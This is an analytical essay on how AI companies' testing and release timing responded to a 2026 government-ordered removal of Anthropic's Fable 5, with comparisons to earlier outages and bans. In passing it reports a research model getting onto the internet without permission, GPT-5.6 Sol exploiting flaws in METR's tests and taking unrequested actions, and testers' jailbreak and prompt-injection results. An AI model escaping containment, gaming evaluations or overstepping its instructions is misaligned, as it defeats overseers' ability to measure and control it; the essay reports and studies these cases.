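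The OpenAI and Google clauses apply when a competitor is careless, not when one disappears. Fable 5's removal took a capable model off the market, so it gave OpenAI no grounds under its clause to weaken its safeguards, but it didn't oblige OpenAI to use the extra room for more testing either. Only a promise like Anthropic's narrower one could apply because a competitor had gone, since that might put the company that made the promise in the lead, but in June the offline models were Anthropic's own.

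A removal could still trigger the other clauses indirectly. If a rival took advantage of the leader's absence by rushing out a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own standards, though not to the rival's level. One hasty release might then lead to others, even after the leader had returned.

### When the leader slows down by choice

Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced on 30 November 2026, gave rivals a different sort of advantage by slightly reducing the threat that Anthropic would launch something better first. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, so rivals had no stranded customers to win. In the single-company calculation, a rival with no opening and no threat of a better model launching first would test for 7.6 weeks instead of 6.4. A training delay should add at most that much testing, because a model that had not begun pretraining in November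 was no threat to a rival's release that month.

Amodei said he wanted to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", though he still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. The extra time was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said the company would extend the delay if not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, so the rise is weak evidence of the delay's effect, but investors clearly weren't alarmed by it.

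OpenAI replied the same day with proposals for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Neither Constantin nor Lotz reported a matching delay.

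OpenAI argued that it had already acted cautiously, "at a real competitive cost", when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after a research model got onto the internet without permission. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report on KSL that summarises OpenAI's October post, confirms the pause and the restart on 1 October. Other accounts put the pause at 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September. But the Reuters report dates the model's escape to 2 September. If that is right and OpenAI stopped immediately, the pause lasted about four weeks, so the figure of 11 days is less certain than the pause itself.

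This was separate from the two-week pause OpenAI had announced in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. At the time, OpenAI also added monitoring, which raised the computing cost of the monitored work by about 20%. Anthropic responded that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Six weeks is a long time commercially when competitors are only months apart, but Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated that the wait would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He expected a longer delay from another part of the announcement, in which Anthropic said that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Unlike a single training delay, this wait repeats with every new model. If it continued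 through the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland estimates, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for a law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, the company continues its research with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. These forecasts depend on a contested model of how AI speeds up its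 own development, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. It is easier to believe that stopping one activity for six weeks has a different effect from slowing every generation of AI models.

### Agreeing to test for longer

In the first two-rival game, both companies earned more if both tested thoroughly than if both rushed, so the obvious solution is to agree to test thoroughly. Many people at AI companies see their position similarly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction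 and said companies must coordinate to survive it.

Agreements between rivals to hold back products are suspect under competition law because companies can use them to raise prices or protect themselves from competition. If OpenAI and Google had agreed to withhold better models for another month, customers who had just lost Fable 5 would have had good reason to object. The companies might answer that they were preventing a disaster, but a court could reasonably ask why that required them to agree on release dates.

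*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei asked in September for an American antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin added that there was nobody in Europe to ask for one. Within days of his request, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

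A lawsuit is only an allegation, and executives who haven't agreed on anything may well be free to say the same thing in public. But the lawsuit still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even general statements about slowing down. A specific promise to delay a release if competitors do the same would be riskier. A removal of a few weeks would hardly leave time to obtain a waiver.

A company can avoid most of this danger by deciding alone to test for longer, but it is at a disadvantage if the others don't do the same. A public rule that sets a minimum testing time would solve both problems, since companies bound by the same law don't need an agreement with each other.

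### Assessors inside the companies

Companies can also let outsiders see how they work. If a rival could tell that its competitors were testing carefully, it would have less reason to rush its own release for fear that they were about to release theirs.

Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

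The first reports made both companies easier to judge. KSL reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. At Anthropic, METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts largely because of this estimate. All of them now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

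This shows that an assessor can change what outsiders believe about a company, but not that rivals will become more careful as a result. A rival that learns its competitor is moving twice as fast may hurry, as Armstrong and colleagues' race model would predict.

The most useful report for a decision about one release would describe how much testing a competitor had done on its next model and how much was left. An assessor could publish that without the companies speaking to each other, though antitrust lawyers might object if the reports also revealed planned release dates. The reports would also have to come out quickly, because if a company can delay a report for several weeks, it may appear after a leader like Fable 5 has returned.

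## June 2026: what rivals released and tested while Anthropic's models were offline

At least two rivals launched important models while Fable 5 was offline. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers two weeks later. Neither launch is good evidence that a company hurried to fill the gap, because Zhipu must have had its model ready beforehand and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after Fable 5 had come back.

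### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June | OpenAI gives the first outside firms access to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 13 June | Zhipu launches GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6, and the government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
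| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The government could limit Mythos 5 to approved organisations, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, put their number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. For a few days, then, far more organisations had permission to use Anthropic's most powerful model than OpenAI's newest one.

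A removal can therefore end in stages. Rivals had two weeks to sell to critical infrastructure operators before some of those operators could return to Anthropic, and five more days to win ordinary customers.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. OpenAI did not sell GPT-5.6 to the general public while its strongest competitor was offline. It released the model in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API nine days after the controls ended, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*.

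### How Fable 5 came back

Fable 5 returned with stricter safeguards, which made it slightly less useful to programmers. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. It had already made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A minor jailbreak gets through a request that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution. More serious ones unlock a particular dangerous behaviour or a whole class of them. Anthropic considered the jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers to be minor. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

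Anthropic's new classifier blocks that technique, but it also catches ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits. Even after Fable 5 returned, programmers whose requests the classifier kept catching still had a reason to try a rival's model.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Its staff will work alongside the government's testers. It set up a team that watches around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks and a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

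These promises mattered to rivals because Anthropic proposed working with the government and other developers on a common voluntary standard. A company planning a release for later in the summer had to expect officials to ask it for similar promises.

### Zhipu's launch a day later

A company can't finish, test and prepare a frontier model for publication in a day. Zhipu almost certainly had GLM-5.2 ready, or nearly ready, before Anthropic received the order, so the removal could have changed the launch date by a few days at most.

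Zhipu announced the model on Saturday, 13 June, but it didn't reach OpenRouter until the following Tuesday. Zhipu may have brought the announcement forward slightly, or it may have planned to launch in steps. The timing fits both explanations equally well, and only a launch date that Zhipu had set before 12 June could show which happened.

Zhipu used the removal in its publicity. Its founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" in a post on X and drew attention to how open GLM-5.2 was, according to Shen. So a rival with a launch already scheduled can take advantage of a removal just by changing its sales pitch, without giving up any testing.

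In the single-company calculation, a rival whose model is almost ready has the strongest reason to stop testing early. Zhipu was in that position, but it had very little testing left to skip. Its launch is therefore weak evidence about how a removal affects safety, even if Zhipu did move it by a day or two.

### When people expected GPT-5.6

The evidence about OpenAI's plans is better, because people were already betting in May on when GPT-5.6 would be released. A researcher noticed a single reference to the model in Codex logs, but the reference soon stopped appearing. On 13 May, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a public release by 30 June at 89%, according to WaveSpeed's *GPT-5.6 Just Showed Up in OpenAI's Codex Logs* (2026).

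That was a month before the removal. Traders already expected a release by about 26 June, when OpenAI announced its preview, so the timing is not evidence that OpenAI sped up.

The market price is limited evidence. WaveSpeed itself thought 89% was a lot of confidence to place in one log entry. The price also reflected the chance of release by a deadline, so it didn't predict the exact day. If OpenAI had originally planned to announce GPT-5.6 on 30 June, it could have moved the announcement forward by four days without surprising anyone.

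*GPT-5.6 Release Date*, an article written before OpenAI's announcement, said that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had reportedly told staff to expect a "meaningful improvement", and that prediction markets heavily favoured a launch in June or July. The mention of July may mean that traders had become less sure of June, but the article is too vague to confirm this. It also said that people had been hearing about an imminent new ChatGPT for months.

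The general release came nine days after the end of June, though traders might still have won their bets if the market's rules counted a limited preview as a public release. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it started with a preview limited to trusted partners because government officials had asked for one after seeing its plans and the model's abilities. The government knew who these partners were. Sam Altman had discussed the release with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, two days earlier, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

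OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and the people defending computer networks. OpenAI went along with it because it thought this was the best route to a wider release within weeks.

But OpenAI also gave its own reason for releasing in phases. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three versions, was below its "Critical" level for hacking, but admitted that tests couldn't cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. So OpenAI might have withheld some features or excluded some customers even without a request. But it objected strongly to the arrangement, so it would probably have let in far more than 20 customers.

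The restriction kept a strong product off the market. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that Sol scored 88.8% on a command-line programming test and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz thought Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but still short of Mythos. With Fable 5 offline, an unrestricted GPT-5.6 might well have been the most capable model on sale.

But OpenAI probably missed out on little of Fable 5's business by accepting the restriction. A full release on 26 June would have come only five days before Fable 5 returned. By the earlier estimate, all rivals together could have won roughly $14 million to $20 million from Fable 5 in that time. OpenAI's own customers brought in far more than that, so it lost more by making them wait for GPT-5.6. It would have had that loss even if Fable 5 had not been removed.

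OpenAI was in regular talks with the officials who had just partly restored Mythos 5, so on 26 June it could reasonably have guessed that Fable 5 would return soon, though it couldn't have known that this was only five days away.

### Did American companies freeze their releases?

For American AI companies' very best models, June was close to a freeze on public releases. Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to the public, and OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers. For 19 days, the public could buy neither company's strongest new model.

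Officials don't seem to have wanted a say in every release. By the start of July, Anthropic had released Sonnet 5, a weaker model, apparently without seeking approval first. But lower-tier models could still be restricted, since OpenAI's preview also covered Terra and Luna, the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6.

Nor did a pause in releases stop development. OpenAI kept working on GPT-5.6 throughout the removal, and by August it was already assessing Astra.

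There is little public evidence on whether the removal changed release dates at Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek or Mistral. DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and Mistral, which is French, had more to gain from customers who had become nervous about American suppliers, but that gave them a reason to hurry only if they had a release nearly ready.

Launch dates alone are a poor guide to what these five companies decided. Any that released a frontier model during the removal had largely finished it beforehand, as Zhipu had. A company that quietly held a model back for more testing would look the same from outside as one with nothing ready. To tell the difference, we would need to know what each company had planned before 12 June.

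### Testing before and after the removal

OpenAI published detailed accounts of its testing both before and after the removal, so the two can be compared. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, seven weeks before the order. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) accompanied the limited preview on 26 June, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accompanied the general release on 9 July.

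| | GPT-5.5, 23 April | GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | GPT-5.6 general release, 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for universal jailbreaks | No amount of computing reported | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Over 700,000 GPU hours |
| Private outside teams attacking safeguards | Yes, for an unstated time | Yes, and continuing | Four firms, for over a month from 3 June |
| UK AI Security Institute's attacks on safeguards | One universal jailbreak, after six hours' work | None reported | Universal jailbreaks in every round so far |
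| Outside tests of abilities or behaviour | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, US and UK government institutes | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, METR | Adds UK institute's tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |

The search for jailbreaks changed the most. OpenAI said it spent "multiple weeks" attacking its own safeguards before the preview. It put the automated part at 700,000 hours of work by an A100, an older type of AI chip, which is about 29 days of work for 1,000 of these chips. Its programs looked for universal jailbreaks using several methods, including trial-and-error learning.

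OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak using CyberGym, a set of long hacking tasks. With the safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

That testing led to a repair, but the zero applies only to an attack OpenAI already knew about, and outside testers kept finding others. The four private firms attacked a version of the product that also showed them the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI called this access unprecedented. Before the general release, OpenAI fixed everything these firms found.

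The UK institute had similar inside information and the exact wording of OpenAI's rules. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak, but when it released GPT-5.6 to the public, the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

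The institute had needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the much heavier testing of GPT-5.6 doesn't seem to have made its safeguards dramatically harder for a skilled, well-informed team to break. A real attacker without the inside information would probably need longer. OpenAI may also have given the institute less help with GPT-5.5, in which case the safeguards could have improved more than these times suggest.

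Officials issued the June order against Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, yet a month later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after testers had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks. A rival deciding how much to test could reasonably conclude that working with officials to find and fix jailbreaks mattered more than eliminating every one.

### Wider testing, with mixed results

OpenAI also replaced several tests of whether a model could speed up AI research, because recent models had nearly mastered one and another included problems that could not be solved under the test conditions. The new tasks include training a small language model faster and writing efficient code for OpenAI's own chips. For outside testing, OpenAI brought in METR, which was not among the testers named for GPT-5.5.

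METR's tests of Sol show why more testing doesn't always give a developer a clearer answer. METR tries to measure the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete by itself. Sol exploited flaws in the tests so often that the result depended on how METR treated the cheating. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the figure was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust, though it judged from other evidence that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

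The security firm Irregular found Sol's hacking abilities equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. On one set of long attack scenarios, Sol succeeded 28% of the time, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Sol's advantage was clearer in OpenAI's own open-ended test, where it got further than GPT-5.5 towards exploiting a memory flaw. If officials restricted GPT-5.6 purely because of its hacking ability, they treated it very differently from GPT-5.5 even though Irregular found little difference between the two.

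The model's own behaviour improved in some respects and worsened in others. Sol followed OpenAI's policy in 98.1% of difficult hacking conversations drawn from real use, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.5. Its rate of safe answers to the most serious biology requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. It was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that users hadn't asked for, though this remained rare.

In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz, who reads these documents closely, called that model's tests "pretty thin" and doubted that they would catch a new dangerous ability. He found the GPT-5.6 preview card light compared with Anthropic's, with many kinds of test missing. OpenAI had expanded its testing a great deal, especially for jailbreaks, but from a base that Mowshowitz considered low.

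### What OpenAI added after 12 June

Outside firms began test attacks on GPT-5.6 on 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so OpenAI didn't start this testing because of the removal. The firms had worked with OpenAI on many earlier launches, and OpenAI must have arranged their access before that date. Testing therefore began at least 23 days before the preview and at least 36 days before the general release. The true periods were probably longer, since some version of GPT-5.6 seems to have existed by mid-May.

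Other parts are much harder to date. OpenAI had already reported the figure of 700,000 hours on 26 June, but it could have done the work before or after the order. To fit all of it into the two weeks between the order and the preview, OpenAI would have needed about 2,100 A100s, or fewer newer chips, running day and night, which a company of its size could easily have managed.

By 9 July, OpenAI was describing its approach as more conservative. It said GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of its previous models, and it gave users an easy way to send a blocked request to a weaker model. It hadn't listed either point among the main findings in June. OpenAI's approach looks a lot like what Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the two companies may have been responding to the same officials. But OpenAI might have tightened its safeguards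 anyway after testers broke them.

Over the 13 days from the preview to the general release, OpenAI continued to repair the safeguards as testers reported problems, and it published the UK institute's findings for the first time. It is less clear whether the safeguards became better at recognising danger. The monitoring system caught 81.6% of the high-risk hacking examples in OpenAI's own difficult test set in June and 80.6% in July. For biology, the figure was 94.8% both times.

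The small preview may also have taught OpenAI little about how ordinary customers would use the model. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early partners. It may have had other early users for GPT-5.6, but the 20 preview customers were very unlikely to send as wide a variety of harmless requests that its filters might block by mistake.

On 3 August, after everyone had access to the model, OpenAI published more test results. These covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a message or web page. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. Among attacks hidden in material that the model read while working on a task, an average of 3.77% succeeded. If OpenAI ran these tests only after the launch, even an extra fortnight had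 not been enough to finish useful testing.

### Two pressures at once

Losing its strongest competitor in June gave OpenAI a reason to release sooner, but government pressure in the same weeks gave it a reason to wait. We can observe only the combined effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the removal alone would have led OpenAI to release its model a week early, and that government pressure alone would have delayed the release by three weeks. The model would then have come out two weeks late, just as it would have if the removal had no effect and the government caused a two-week delay. We can't tell from the release date which of these happened.

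A comparison with a rival that the US government couldn't easily restrain might have helped. Zhipu is the obvious candidate, but it launched too soon after the removal to change its decision about testing. Records of OpenAI's launch plans from before 12 June, and of each later change, would be much better evidence.

The two pressures were also connected, because the same government created both. Without the order against Anthropic, officials might not have asked OpenAI to start with 20 customers, or OpenAI might have refused.

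OpenAI's heavier testing also has several possible explanations. Its model was more capable, it had been strengthening its safeguards with each release, and the government's request gave it two more weeks in which it couldn't sell to the public anyway. Fear of an order like the one against Anthropic could also have contributed. That fear can't explain why OpenAI started the outside attacks, which began before the removal, but it may help explain why OpenAI continued them for over a month.

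The government's request probably delayed GPT-5.6's general release by up to two weeks, and OpenAI used at least some of that time for further testing. There is no good evidence that Fable 5's absence made OpenAI release sooner. If the removal affected OpenAI's timing at all, it more likely slowed the release by making the request much harder to refuse.

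## Outages, national bans and bans by a single customer

Fable 5's removal was short, worldwide and ordered by a government, so it is hard to tell which of those conditions mattered to rivals. Six smaller cases from 2023 to 2026 differed from it in length, cause and reach. Where rivals responded quickly, they mostly offered models they had already finished, which can win customers without shortening testing. Releasing a new model sooner is a separate decision, and the closest example among the six is OpenAI's hurried contract with the Pentagon.

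| Case | Length | Cause | Rivals' first move | Evidence of changed testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT outage, June 2025 | 15 hours, partial | Faulty server update | Serve visitors with existing models | Too short to affect a release |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Four weeks | Privacy order | Google kept Bard out of the EU until July | Privacy review delayed Bard; link to the ban unproven |
| OpenAI's withdrawal from China, 2024 | Indefinite | OpenAI's decision | Discounts and help with switching | The offers used existing models |
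| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Indefinite, after a long phase-out | Dispute over permitted uses | OpenAI signed a contract within hours | The Pentagon tested replacements for months |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Six months | Historically false pictures | Existing image generators stayed on sale | Unclear |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Withdrawn after three days | Excessive flattery | Little to gain, as ChatGPT stayed on sale | OpenAI changed its own tests; effect on rivals unclear |

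### Outages of a few hours

Late on 9 June 2025, a routine update restarted networking software on the servers that run ChatGPT, and many of them lost their connections. OpenAI needed about 15 hours to restore everything, partly because it had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers. At worst, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, so users could often get an answer by trying again.

Some of those users probably turned to rival models, but the popular figures are weak evidence of this. Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025) reported that searches for the Chinese model DeepSeek rose 109% that day and searches for Claude rose 95%. Digital Journal gave the same 95% figure for Claude, but as a projection from an average of 149,441 searches a day to an expected 291,181. Even actual searches don't show that anyone used a rival's model or came back to it the next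 day.

Users can easily switch to another chatbot for an afternoon. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 AI chatbot users and found that only 17.6% relied on one platform, while the median user had three. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that four popular apps each used several models, so apps like these may also be able to send their requests to another company when one supplier fails.

A rival can't do much with a new model in that time. In the single-company example, the leader's absence was worth $20 million a week to a rival with a new model, so a complete 15-hour outage would be worth about $1.8 million. A rival that had tested for four weeks and planned to test for 6.4 would lose about $18 million by releasing immediately, after counting the ordinary sales it would gain from an earlier launch. Releasing would pay only if the rival was within six days of its planned date and could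 launch the moment the outage began. With a partial outage, it would have to be even closer to that date.

Rivals may also be down at the same time. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which helps deliver about a fifth of the world's websites, lasted about five and a half hours and disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*, 2025). Neither company could win many customers from the other while both services were disrupted.

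ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all went down at the same time on 3 September 2026 (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*). Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT, according to *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026). Users switching from one failed chatbot may have overloaded the other two, or all three may have shared a fault. Anthropic's early statement that Claude had "elevated errors" fits either explanation. If overload was the cause, a rival hoping to gain from the next outage would do better to keep spare servers than to have a new model ready.

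### Italy's ban and the launch of Bard

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing huge amounts of personal data to train its models. Other developers trained their models on similar data, so the objection could apply to them too.

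Google, the obvious rival, had opened its chatbot, Bard, to people in the United States and Britain ten days before the ban, so it could in principle have offered Bard to Italians too. But Google didn't launch Bard in the EU until 13 July, eleven weeks after ChatGPT returned to Italy.

Privacy rules contributed a good deal to the delay. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google for the EU, said the company had not given it enough information about Bard, and Google postponed a launch planned for that week. The Italian ban may have contributed by making the Irish regulator more demanding or Google more careful. But the commission could have asked the same questions without the ban, and Google had already left the EU out of Bard's first launch before the ban began. There is no good reason to think the ban brought Bard to Europe sooner.

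Whatever caused the delay, Google may not have spent it on safety testing, because it had to explain to a regulator how it handled personal data.

Italy's ban also left rivals fewer customers to win than the number of Italians who used ChatGPT, because some users got around it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians turned to tools that hide a user's location, and that programmers' output recovered fairly quickly. Those tools can't restore access during an outage or a worldwide removal.

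*Beyond Code* (2025) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere and estimated that the ban cut their output on open-source projects by 6.4%. Beginners' output fell by 15.2%, while more experienced programmers showed no significant change. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed open to Italians, but *Beyond Code* overlooks it in arguing that nobody had another general chatbot to switch to.

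*Beyond Code* also tested whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant. If many had, the ban should have done less harm to projects in the programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% on those projects and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. The gap is consistent with some switching, but it could be due to chance. A rival already on sale can evidently fail to win many of the people who lose a free product, at least if the rival charges and those people expect the free product to return.

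### OpenAI leaves China

Chinese developers had much more warning. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed them that from 9 July it would block their traffic to its API, the interface programmers use to build a model into their own products. OpenAI had never officially supported China, but TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024) reports that local companies had been building applications on the API.

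Chinese AI companies responded within days. Zhipu was the first, with what it called a "special house-moving plan", according to the South China Morning Post. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reported that nearly ten others soon offered discounted help with switching. Two years later, Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 during the Fable 5 removal.

Baidu's offer was probably the most elaborate. According to Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* (2024), new customers got 50 million free tokens for its ERNIE 3.5 model, and those leaving OpenAI got more, in proportion to their previous use. Baidu also offered free software to move applications across, free training to adapt its models to a customer's work, and advice from its staff. The offer ran until 25 July. 01.AI promised to replace OpenAI's service at half price. Zhipu gave away 150 million tokens and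 Tencent 100 million, according to the Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*.

All these offers could begin immediately because the models were already running. Two weeks was enough time to write a migration guide and cut a price. Customers could also use the notice to test a replacement before they lost the original, which Fable 5's users had no chance to do.

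The discounts were only partly a response to OpenAI. Fortune (2024) described a price war among Chinese AI companies in May, a month before the emails, when China already had more than 200 large language models. Companies may have already planned some of the June price cuts and then presented them as a response to OpenAI.

OpenAI's withdrawal had no end date, and in the single-company example an indefinite removal shortened the best testing time by more than two weeks. So a Chinese developer with a new model almost ready had some reason to hurry that summer. But the value of the opening was doubtful, because about ten companies were competing for it, several were giving their products away, and each could win customers with a model it already had.

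### The Pentagon replaces Claude

In early 2026, Claude, supplied by the software company Palantir, was the only frontier model on the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes and threatened to cut the company off. By 19 February, talks about bringing OpenAI, Google and xAI onto the classified systems had become more urgent.

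On Friday 27 February the administration said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Pentagon had begun working on an alternative while the talks with Anthropic were failing, but they still reached agreement very quickly for a contract covering military secrets.

The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the condition Anthropic had resisted. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argued that other terms protected the same limits. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, never on weapons or other equipment in the field. It would keep control of its safeguards, including classifiers that could refuse a request, and involve its own security-cleared staff. OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company.

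Over the weekend, Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the added restrictions "window dressing". Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies on autonomous weapons. Others asked about location records and similar data that the government can buy.

By Monday 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on new wording that barred the intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first version had mentioned only "private information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

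Sam Altman said on the Saturday that OpenAI's Pentagon deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Two days later he told staff that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said OpenAI had moved quickly to calm the fight between the government and the industry, which he feared could end with the government taking over an AI company or forcing one to supply it. He may have been sincere, but OpenAI also gained a customer that its competitor had just lost.

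OpenAI lost some goodwill among other customers by moving so quickly. A campaign urged people to leave ChatGPT, and Claude passed it to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position earlier that week, which probably made the reaction worse.

It is less clear that OpenAI cut short any testing. OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards weren't ready, and that it had been working on them since. According to Kahn's account of the deal, OpenAI had yet to build some of the technical limits. So it may have signed the contract before finishing the safeguards, but signing doesn't in itself put a model into use.

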